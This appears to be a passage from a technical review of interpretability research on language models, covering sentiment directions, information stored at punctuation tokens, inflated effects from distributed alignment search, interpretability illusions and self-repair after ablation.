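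Because the test includes only reviews that the model classified correctly, an intervention can lower accuracy but never raise it. The comparison with random directions rules this out as the reason for the large loss. However, the results do not cover reviews that the model misclassified, and the two labels cannot represent mixed or mildly favourable verdicts. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could be split into several more specific ones.

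### How sentiment gets to a comma

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so attention heads must copy any sentiment information found there from other words. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation, in which the model collects information about a phrase or a person at an intermediate token and later reads it from there.

They traced the process first in GPT-2 small, where nine attention heads are mainly responsible for the sentiment judgement on the templated reviews. Some heads at the final token read the adjective and the verb directly. Others, in layers 8 and 9, read sentiment from the second "movie" (in "This movie is"), where heads in layers 6 and 7 have copied it from the adjective and verb. This indirect route matters little in such a short prompt. Altering what the two main copying heads passed along it shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%.

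The sentiment direction carries most of the information this circuit uses from the adjective and the verb. Patching the circuit at those two words along the sentiment direction alone reduced the logit difference by 54.8% and switched 58.3% of answers. Patching all directions at the same words reduced the logit difference by 75% and switched 97% of answers. The single direction produced about 73% of the full effect on the logit difference, but only about 60% as many switched answers.

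Summarisation matters more in longer texts. In one set of short stories, John hates parties and avoids them, Mary loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The text ends with "John feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model tested that could do this. Its attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and copied information from there to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it.

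To measure how much the commas contribute, the researchers replaced what attention heads read from part of each story with what they read from the same part of a story with the preferences reversed. They kept the heads' attention weights fixed so that the replacement could not shift attention to other words. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced the logit difference by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%, so the commas mattered about as much as the words they summarise. Replacing both reduced it by 75%. The experiment replaced everything the heads read at those positions, so it shows where the information is but not how many directions it takes up.

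Punctuation matters more, relative to the preferences, as more text separates them from the question. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences between the preferences and the question, for example about the characters' hats. With no extra text, swapping the full stop after a preference had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the preference itself. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

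In real reviews, removing the sentiment direction from the commas' states hurt performance as much as replacing those states entirely. For this task, nothing else stored at the commas had a measurable further effect. This is the study's strongest evidence that sentiment information is concentrated in one direction, but it applies only to commas, which carry only part of the judgement.

### Storage at punctuation in other models

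Researchers have since found the same pattern for other kinds of information. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compared false statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with true versions naming Toronto. In LLaMA-2-13B, one group of states that affected the model's verdict was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The largest LLaMA model also summarised statements at these positions, but less consistently across contexts.

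The pattern does not hold in every model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer short logic puzzles, then set the states of some tokens to zero. Full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and no layer of Google's Gemma. Even the GPT-2 result may overstate the role of summaries. The puzzles end with a question, so the model presumably produces its answer at the question mark, and in late layers any model depends on the state at the token where it produces its answer.

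A second experiment avoids this problem by swapping only the first full stop. For example, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with that of the full stop after "Ben is purple" in another prompt, then asked whether Ben is purple. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the inserted sentence rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect in Gemma. A full stop can therefore hold a usable summary of its sentence, though in the DeepSeek model the swap worked at only one layer.

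*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested a practical consequence by restricting attention so that each token could see only the first few tokens of the text, its nearest neighbours, and separators such as commas and full stops. Without retraining, Llama-3-8B performed about as well as before on a set of maths word problems, while storing less than half the usual data about earlier tokens. The model can evidently do this task without attending to distant content words if the separators remain. The result does not show how many directions the separators use.

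A cruder test is to delete punctuation from the prompt itself. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing punctuation and common function words lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, and lowered it more on questions about facts scattered through a long text. But removing these tokens also makes a text harder to understand, so the drop in accuracy may not come from losing summaries stored at those tokens.

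*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports emotional information at a similarly neutral token in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers computed a direction for each of 171 emotions from stories the model had written, then measured each direction's coefficient at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. Good news from the user raised the coefficients for "happy" and "proud", and news of a loss raised the one for "sad". The coefficients at the colon also predicted those in the reply.

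To test whether the model uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and added an emotion direction at the words describing some of them. From the choices, they gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The added vectors were half as long as a typical state, so, as with other steering, the result doesn't show how much an ordinary choice depends on these directions.

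### Is one direction enough in newer models?

A single sentiment direction treats positive and negative as opposite ends of one scale. Venkatesh (*Negative Before Positive*, 2026) questions this using sentences about being accepted by or rejected from a PhD programme, each compared with a neutral sentence about an email. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, patching had its greatest effect earlier in the network for bad news (14–27% of the way through) than for good news (53–66%). The scoring weakens this result, because only one of the six words counted as negative, "sorry", is clearly negative. The others are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary" and "received", so the score may partly measure neutral replies.

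*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether one direction is enough, using Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, in four tones and for four audiences. They subtracted the model's state for the negative text in each pair from its state for the positive one, then averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction. When they averaged the differences for new events, separately for tone and audience, the results had cosine similarities of 0.95–0.98 with the shared direction.

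For individual pairs, however, the shared direction contained only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference. The two results are compatible because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. If one pair differs by (1, 2) and another by (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), which lies exactly along the first axis, even though that axis contains only 1/5 of each pair's squared length.

Part of the remainder depends on tone and audience. Du and colleagues used it to predict whether a pair was formal or casual, or meant for children or specialists, and did better than with shuffled labels. They also added tone directions, perpendicular to the sentiment direction, to Llama's states while it was writing. A judge model chose the resulting text as the better match for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the texts kept the right sentiment. With 4,096 numbers per state,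 the added vector was about 0.78 times as long as the state itself, so this too was a large change.

The 17–30% does not measure how much of the sentiment judgement the direction carries, because a positive and a negative account of the same event also differ in their wording and in what happened, and much of the remaining difference may not affect the verdict. None of these tests removed the shared direction while a model judged sentiment, so they do not show whether the 71% loss in Pythia-2.8b would recur in newer models.

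## Can a learned direction have more effect than the network gives it?

On the sentiment templates, swapping the entire states moves the logit difference by exactly 100%, but the DAS direction that Tigges and colleagues trained moved it by 109.8%, so part of the state seemed to have more effect than the whole. Such scores are common for trained directions. On 29 grammar tasks from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the way DAS trains its directions.

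### Why a part can exceed the whole

Suppose two prompts produce states that differ by Δ at some site, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference there. A small change c in the state then moves the logit difference by about w·c. Patching the whole state changes it by Δ, so the effect is w·Δ. An interchange along a direction d changes the state by (d·Δ)d, so the effect is (w·d)(d·Δ).

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, the changes along them add up to Δ, so their effects on the output add up to w·Δ, the effect of changing the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions, taken together, move the output the opposite way. This sum is exact if the rest of the network is linear and approximate otherwise.

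Take a state of two numbers in which only the first affects the output, so w = (1, 0), and let the prompts differ by Δ = (3, 4):

| What we exchange | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (3, 4) | 3 |
| The direction (0.894, 0.447) | (4, 2) | 4 |
| The rest, (−0.447, 0.894) | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| The direction of the change, (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 3 |
| The direction of the gradient, (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |

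The most effective direction lies halfway between the change and the gradient. The prompts differ most in the second number, which has no effect on the output. Exchanging along this direction turns part of that difference into a change in the first number, which rises by 4 even though the prompts differ there by only 3.

With Δ = (0, 4), the prompts differ only in the second coordinate, which does not affect the output, so patching the whole state has no effect. Exchanging only the component along (0.707, 0.707) still changes the state by (2, 2) and moves the output by 2, while exchanging the rest moves it by −2. An experimenter who tried only that direction would wrongly conclude that the model uses a difference between the prompts at this site.

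For one pair of prompts, a single direction can have an effect of at most (w·Δ + |w||Δ|)/2. This is (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times the effect of the whole state, where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The ratio is 4/3 in the first example, where cos θ is 0.6, and 3.4 when θ is 80 degrees. When one direction has to serve many pairs, Tanyel and Ayvaz average the products wΔᵀ into a symmetric matrix M. The mean effect of a direction d is then dᵀMd, which lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, and we can compute this range before training anything. The mean effect of the whole state is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

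### How the training objective sets the size of the effect

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the target answer becomes more probable. The loss therefore keeps falling as the direction's effect grows, even after that effect matches the whole state's. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises effects larger or smaller than the full effect, which is the change in the logit difference when one prompt replaces the other entirely.

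They first made the comparison at the last token after the last layer, where patching the whole state produces exactly the full effect. They tested 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks involving grammar, sentiment, facts and names, for a total of 1,168 combinations of model and task. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the full effect in 1,103 of them, and its median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full effect. With squared error and the same starting directions, its effect differed from the full effect by a median of 3.0%. Since only the loss changed, it must account for most of the excess.

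The angle between the gradient and the average change in the state also predicted how large the excess could get. In tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which allows a single direction to have up to about 3.3 times the full effect. The median error in predicting the largest effect a search could find ranged from 2.1% to 5.6% across models. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its final scores and so fits the linear approximation less well.

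DAS's larger effect doesn't seem to depend on whole-state patching also transferring something that works against the target feature. Some *CausalGym* pairs, such as "senators" and "minister", change the noun along with its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs in which only the number changes, and DAS still exceeded the full effect in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun did not change the output on average. Overfitting to the training examples doesn't explain the excess either. On factual prompts held out of training, DAS exceeded the full effect in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could.

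This also happens in larger models. Within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of DAS relative to the full effect was typically 16–29% greater in the largest of three models than in the smallest.

### Why one direction nearly always suffices just before the output

As in the sentiment task, the choice between two answers depends on the final state's coefficient along a single direction, apart from the effect of the final normalisation, however the model computed that state. Exchanging this coefficient produces almost exactly the full effect, as in the last row of the example, even if the information was spread over hundreds of directions ten layers earlier.

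More directions matter when a task has more possible answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom handed a book to" with the name that appears only once, here "Anna". With twenty names in use, the best single direction fell short of the full effect in every model, while DAS subspaces of rank 16 or more exceeded it in every case. The rank found at the end of a network may therefore depend mainly on how many answers the task compares.

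Arora and colleagues argue that one direction should be enough in every layer for a feature with only two values. Information about the input can reach the output only through the residual stream, so each layer must hold the feature at one or more tokens. But the feature need not lie along one direction, because a model could mark the plural of "author" along one direction and the plural of "senator" along another, then combine them later. Arora and colleagues rule this out by assuming the linear representation hypothesis. A single direction is therefore evidence for concentration if it works in an early or middle layer on words that weren't used to fit it. Success after the last layer is weak evidence because it is almost guaranteed.

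### Learned effects inside the network

Patching the whole state at a single token in a middle layer may not produce the full effect, because later layers still use information from the other tokens. Whole-state patching can also exceed the full effect. In Pythia-410m, patching the whole states at the adjective and verb of a film review moved the logit difference by 120–122% of the full effect in two layers. The effect of patching a learned direction should therefore be compared with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site.

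Tanyel and Ayvaz measured both effects in six small models on 78 tasks, for each part of the sentence at every second layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the prompt could reach. At 4,300 sites, the whole state had no significant effect, even when they patched it together with another part of the sentence, but the DAS direction still moved the output. The median of these effects was 4% of the full effect, though one in ten was above 43%.

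Much of the excess arises because patching along a learned direction can change attention weights. A head that gives a token little weight passes on little of what that token's state contains. Patching along a learned direction can raise this weight where patching the whole state barely changes it. Freezing all later attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect.

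The comparison varies considerably by site in film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The figures below are percentages of the full effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over 100 pairs of reviews of this form. Each whole-state figure is either the effect of patching the site alone or the effect it adds when another part of the sentence is also patched, whichever was larger in training.

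| Site | Whole state | DAS direction | DAS direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 50 | 31 | 30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 54 | 53 | 44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 10 | 86 | 9 |
| The second "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Last token, after the last layer | 100 | 298 | 298 |

At "sweet" in layer 8, one direction has about the same effect as all 896 numbers of the state. We would expect this if the sentiment information there lay along that direction. At "cherished" in layer 10, a map of DAS scores would show a major site of sentiment processing, but the state there passes on only a tenth of the full effect.

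Inside the network, the result also depended on the training target. When DAS was trained with a squared error against the full effect, its effect exceeded the whole state's by a median of 9% of the full effect. It ended close to the whole state's effect when that effect, measured at each site, was the target instead.

Directions found without training on the output did not show the excess. Outside IOI, the difference in means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state, summed over all sites. This is better evidence for concentration than a high DAS score, because nobody chose these directions for their effect. It suggests that on simple two-answer tasks, a single direction per site accounts for most of what the site contributes to the answer. But 0.88 is a total, so the direction's effect could still be too large or too small at some sites or for some pairs.

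Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing any learned direction with the whole state at the same site. The researcher measures the effect of the whole state, alone and in combination with another part of the sentence, and reports the ratio between the direction's effect and the whole state's. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the excess isn't further evidence about the site. If the whole state has no effect, the direction's effect is no evidence that the model uses the site. Freezing attention then shows how much of the effect runs through changed attention weights. The check takes at most five runs of the model per test pair, but it compares only the sizes of effects, and a direction can match the whole state's effect while working by a different mechanism.

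### What the check changes in published results

A typical *CausalGym* pair is "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". Arora and colleagues swapped the coefficient along one direction between the two sentences and measured how far the log odds moved towards the other verb. They took the best position in each layer and averaged over layers. In Pythia-1b, the average was 10.74 for DAS, 3.66 for a linear probe, 3.17 for the difference in means and 0.03 for a random direction.

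They suspected that DAS owed part of this lead to training on the model's output. As a control, they replaced the correct answers with unrelated words, "dog" and "give", and trained again. If a method can make the model produce these words just as easily, its success on the real task may have little to do with grammar. After they subtracted the control scores, the probe scored 4.24, DAS 3.34 and the difference in means 3.09. The probe also scored highest in every other model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS even found effective directions in a randomly initialised network.

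Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those for whole-state patching. They found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the two sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. With the error corrected, the probes and the difference in means came close to whole-state patching on the affected tasks, and DAS still scored higher. Ranking methods by effect size therefore favours the method trained to produce a large effect, which may not be the one that best identifies the feature.

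Conclusions about where information travels held up better. In Arora and colleagues' account, Pythia-1b chooses "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" by copying the negation to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching had its largest effects along the same path.

The 109.8% for sentiment may not reliably exceed 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on the same model, Pythia-1.4b, with three starting points and got an average of 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85% to 137%. In five of the seven models they tried, the band included 100% for every training run. In Pythia-410m, the direction scored 198.8%, and its band reached 100% only after an extra allowance for the small number of prompts. The original code trains the direction only at the adjective but calculates the score by swapping it at every token, so the direction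 was not trained to maximize that score.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues had already described in 2023 how a direction could change a model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it weren't always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

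Suppose we patch a run on input 1 by replacing its coefficient along (0.707, 0.707, 0) with the one from input 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third number hasn't changed. Patching along this direction turns the difference in the disconnected number into a change in the dormant one, as in the example above where Δ was (0, 4). Patching the whole state would also produce 5, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not reveal the problem.

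Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part. An MLP in this model computes 3,072 intermediate values and uses a matrix to reduce them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the intermediate values have no effect on the MLP's output. The researchers trained one DAS direction among these intermediate values and another in the residual stream, and tested both with new names and sentence templates. In the table, a fall of 100% means that on average the model no longer prefers the correct name, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong one.

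| What they exchanged | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediate values of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

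The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output by itself is removed. Swapping the entire MLP activation slightly helps the model. The researchers found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the original direction is unlikely to reflect something the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

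They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because everything that earlier layers compute at a token passes through it. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when they removed the part that doesn't affect the relevant heads, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads' attention was most sensitive to. This is good evidence that the direction is close to one the model uses. But searching there only reduces the risk, because the direction still had a larger effect than the whole state, and the 4,300 sites where only the learned direction worked were all in the residual stream.

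In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for an illusion would also reject good directions. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the input, but part of it is perpendicular to the output weights (0, 2, 1). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an exchange along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, the vector has length 0.45, and an exchange along a direction requires length 1. Scaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because this network's output depends on a single direction, which is all that remains of any candidate after the perpendicular part is removed. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

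Wu and colleagues also treat a switch in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They warn that a relative fall in the logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%. The warning is sound in general, but GPT-2 started with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. A fall of 46.7% would bring the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large change but would rarely switch the answer.

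Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. In it, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL give the wrong location for a landmark, but they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions may be able to do that, a weakness the IOI result does not share.

The two groups agree that such directions are common, and much of their dispute is about what to call them. Wu and colleagues would call a well-supported case latent causal structure in the network, which may reasonably describe what the network could do after an intervention. But the small effect of exchanging the whole MLP activation is better evidence of where the model keeps the information it uses than the effect a trained direction can have there.

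### More flexible maps can fit almost anything

DAS can only rotate a state before exchanging some of its coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, also allowed nonlinear transformations, as long as they can be undone. They proved that almost any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm that performs the same task, however the network really works. The proof's main assumptions are that every input leaves a distinct state in each layer and that some state in each layer leads to each possible output. Under these assumptions, a complicated enough transformation can make every exchange produce a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

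Their experiments show that training can find such matches. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for IOI that first determines the order of the names. With a nonlinear transformation, exchanges produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so they did not show where the network stored the result of each comparison.

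Two findings make this problem less serious. The nonlinear maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names, so testing on new material exposes at least some of these false matches. In Pythia-410m, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that linear maps depend more on what the model has learned than nonlinear maps do, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally.

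The theorem doesn't make a claim about a few directions empty, because such a claim allows only linear maps. This also means the claim can't cover information stored in a nonlinear form. Linear maps can still inflate effects. They sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, and the excess effect Tanyel and Ayvaz report requires only a single direction.

### When a trained subspace should beat the whole state

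Some tests require more precision than whole-state patching can offer. *RAVEL* (2024) measures whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its continent. Patching the whole state transfers every attribute at once, so it should fail, and MIB, a 2025 benchmark, reports that it fails completely on *RAVEL*'s pairs. A trained subspace that succeeds there has separated one attribute from the rest, so its advantage over whole-state patching is not a sign that its effect is inflated.

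The best method on *RAVEL* was a version of DAS that trains both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others. It did well using a subspace with 4% of the available dimensions. In a state of 4,096 numbers, that would be about 160 directions, far more than one or two. PCA and sparse autoencoders did worst. Even the trained subspaces could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though they could separate language from continent.

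*RAVEL* and most of MIB measure how often the answer changes as intended, which can only partly reveal an inflated effect. If whole-state patching already switches every answer, a learned direction cannot score higher, even if it moves the output further. The excess does appear where whole-state patching often fails. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS produced the intended answer in a median of 33% of pairs at the sites inside the network where it had the larger effect, compared with a median of 16% for whole-state patching.

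The trained subspaces in *RAVEL* also failed in early layers on entities outside the training data, possibly because the model has not yet retrieved the attribute at that depth. The subspace could then separate the training entities only by their names, so for a new city it would contain no attribute value to swap.

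## Why does behaviour partly survive when an important direction is removed?

Removing the sentiment direction from every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b still left 29% of the logit difference. Tigges and colleagues suggested, as one explanation, that later components made up for part of the loss. In this effect, called self-repair, later parts of a model change their contributions after an earlier part is removed, so the output changes less than it would if those contributions had stayed the same. An ablation can therefore understate how much the removed part contributed.

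### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and erasure

The best-studied case is the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where the correct answer is the name that appears only once. Three attention heads, called name-movers, copy that name to the last token. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that these heads directly add 2.52 to the logit difference between the two names, almost as much as the model's total of 2.57. Yet setting the outputs of all three heads to zero reduced the logit difference only to 2.29. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first mapped this circuit, had already found eight backup name-mover heads, which contribute more when the usual ones are missing.

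In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with whole layers. When they removed one attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token.

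A model can also repair itself without a spare copy. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose an early component adds x to a token's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net effect of 0.3x. If we delete the early component, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that behave this way.

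Researchers have also traced part of self-repair to normalisation. Before computing the final scores, the model rescales the last state to a standard size. If an ablation makes that state a fifth smaller, the rescaling makes every remaining contribution a quarter larger.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They say the parts that seem to compensate were already responding to the signal before it was removed.

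### One or two neurons at the core of a verdict

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, for example by naming another city. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs depending on the model.

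Ahmad and colleagues intervened on single neurons. Each neuron in an MLP has an activation that multiplies a fixed vector, called the neuron's write direction, and the MLP's output is the sum of these products. They searched for neurons, and similar small units in attention heads, whose write directions raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "wrong". They identified one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models as the core of the verdict.

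The experiment measured the core's importance by replacing its activation with its activation on the partner statement. The total effect in the table is the logit difference in favour of the correct answer, summed over the true and the false statement.

| Model | Core neurons | Total effect, intact | After swapping the core | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
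| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries more than half of the total effect. But swapping the entire state at every token would give each statement its partner's verdict, changing Llama's total effect from 7.78 to −7.78, a difference of 15.56. Swapping only the core changed it by 4.11, or 26% of that difference. By the measure used in the earlier interchange experiments, swapping the core moved the models' output only 26–28% of the way to the partner's verdict, and on average the models still gave the correct verdict.

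That is still a great deal for one of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3-8B.

### How far an ablation moves the core

Let a be the core's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their contrast is Δ = a′ − a. If an intervention sets the activation to v, Ahmad and colleagues define its dose as λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. The dose is +1 if the activation keeps its original value, −1 if it takes the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, where the activation does not distinguish between the two statements.

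Setting an activation to zero can give very different doses, as these two pairs show:

| Activation on the true and false statement | Midpoint | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 1 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 and 2 | 3 | −3 | +3 |

For the true statement in the first pair, Δ is −2 − 4 = −6, so the dose is 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3, slightly past neutral. In the second pair, Δ is −2 and the dose is 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3, which means zero is three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation.

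In the second pair, the ablation pushes both statements towards "false". Testing only the true statement would therefore show a large loss, while testing only the false one would show an improvement. But the neuron has the same activation on both statements, so it carries no information about which one is true. Ablations should therefore be tested on both classes.

Replacing the activation with its mean over a balanced dataset gives a neutral dose on average, but not for every pair. If the mean were 1, the second pair would receive doses of −2 and +2. The largest dose that Ahmad and colleagues observed under mean ablation had a magnitude of 5.1. Replacing the activation with one from a randomly chosen statement has two about equally likely outcomes: a statement of the same class leaves the core almost unchanged, and one of the other class roughly swaps it.

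### Parts that were already pushing back

Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to a series of doses and measured how much a later component contributed at each. They swapped that component's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. A positive contribution E supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. For most components, E followed a straight line:

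E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, which raises the score of "false", has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model (−0.76 measured), −0.39 with the core at neutral, and about 0 with the core swapped (+0.04 measured).

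Neutralising the core raises this neuron's contribution by 0.4 because the neuron was already pushing against the verdict, and it pushes less when the core's signal is weaker. Someone who saw only the rise might conclude that a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. They call one with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on. A relay's contribution shrinks along with the core's, which adds to the damage from an ablation, whereas a counterweight reduces that damage.

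Of the 81 components that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The search covered only units linked to words about truth, so this ratio is weak evidence about the rest of the network. A nonzero slope also indicates only that a component responds to the core, not that its response is linear.

To test whether the contributions changed linearly with dose, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. If a component switched on only after the core's signal was lost, its contribution would instead stay level up to some dose and then rise.

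The evidence that responses follow a straight line is good but not decisive. Interpolating between the measured points on either side of each new dose gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, so the responses curve a little. Each point is also an average over hundreds of pairs, which could hide thresholds that differ from pair to pair. Beyond a dose of −1, where the activation is further from neutral than on either statement, most responses level off and the line no longer fits.

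The model's weights partly predict which components respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's write direction with the weights through which each later component reads the residual stream. Components whose read weights matched the write direction better tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55–0.82. This supports the idea that the response is built into the network and not created by the ablation. However, the match cannot predict a slope's sign, and it is about as closely related to a component's contribution in the intact model as to its slope.

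Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights the researchers checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping an activation doesn't shorten the final state the way deleting a component can.

### Are backup heads counterweights too?

Gong and colleagues describe self-repair differently, saying that a backup head is dormant while the usual heads work and becomes important only when they fail. To find backups, they measured the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then with the three name-movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew.

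This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. Of the standard methods the researchers tried for estimating each head's importance from the intact model alone, the best scored 0.67. But ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with the name-movers' output size in the intact model scored 0.93. When the researchers removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the first ranking's score fell to about 0.40, so the growth depends on which heads are missing.

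The direct contributions to the logit difference show where the repair came from:

| Attention heads | Intact model | Name-movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

About half of the repair came from the backups, and the rest came from heads that had, on balance, been lowering the logit difference, as we would expect of counterweights. The backups fit that description less well, because they were already contributing to the correct answer before the name-movers were removed.

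The model's behaviour depends on the backups' response. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, presumably because other components responded in turn.

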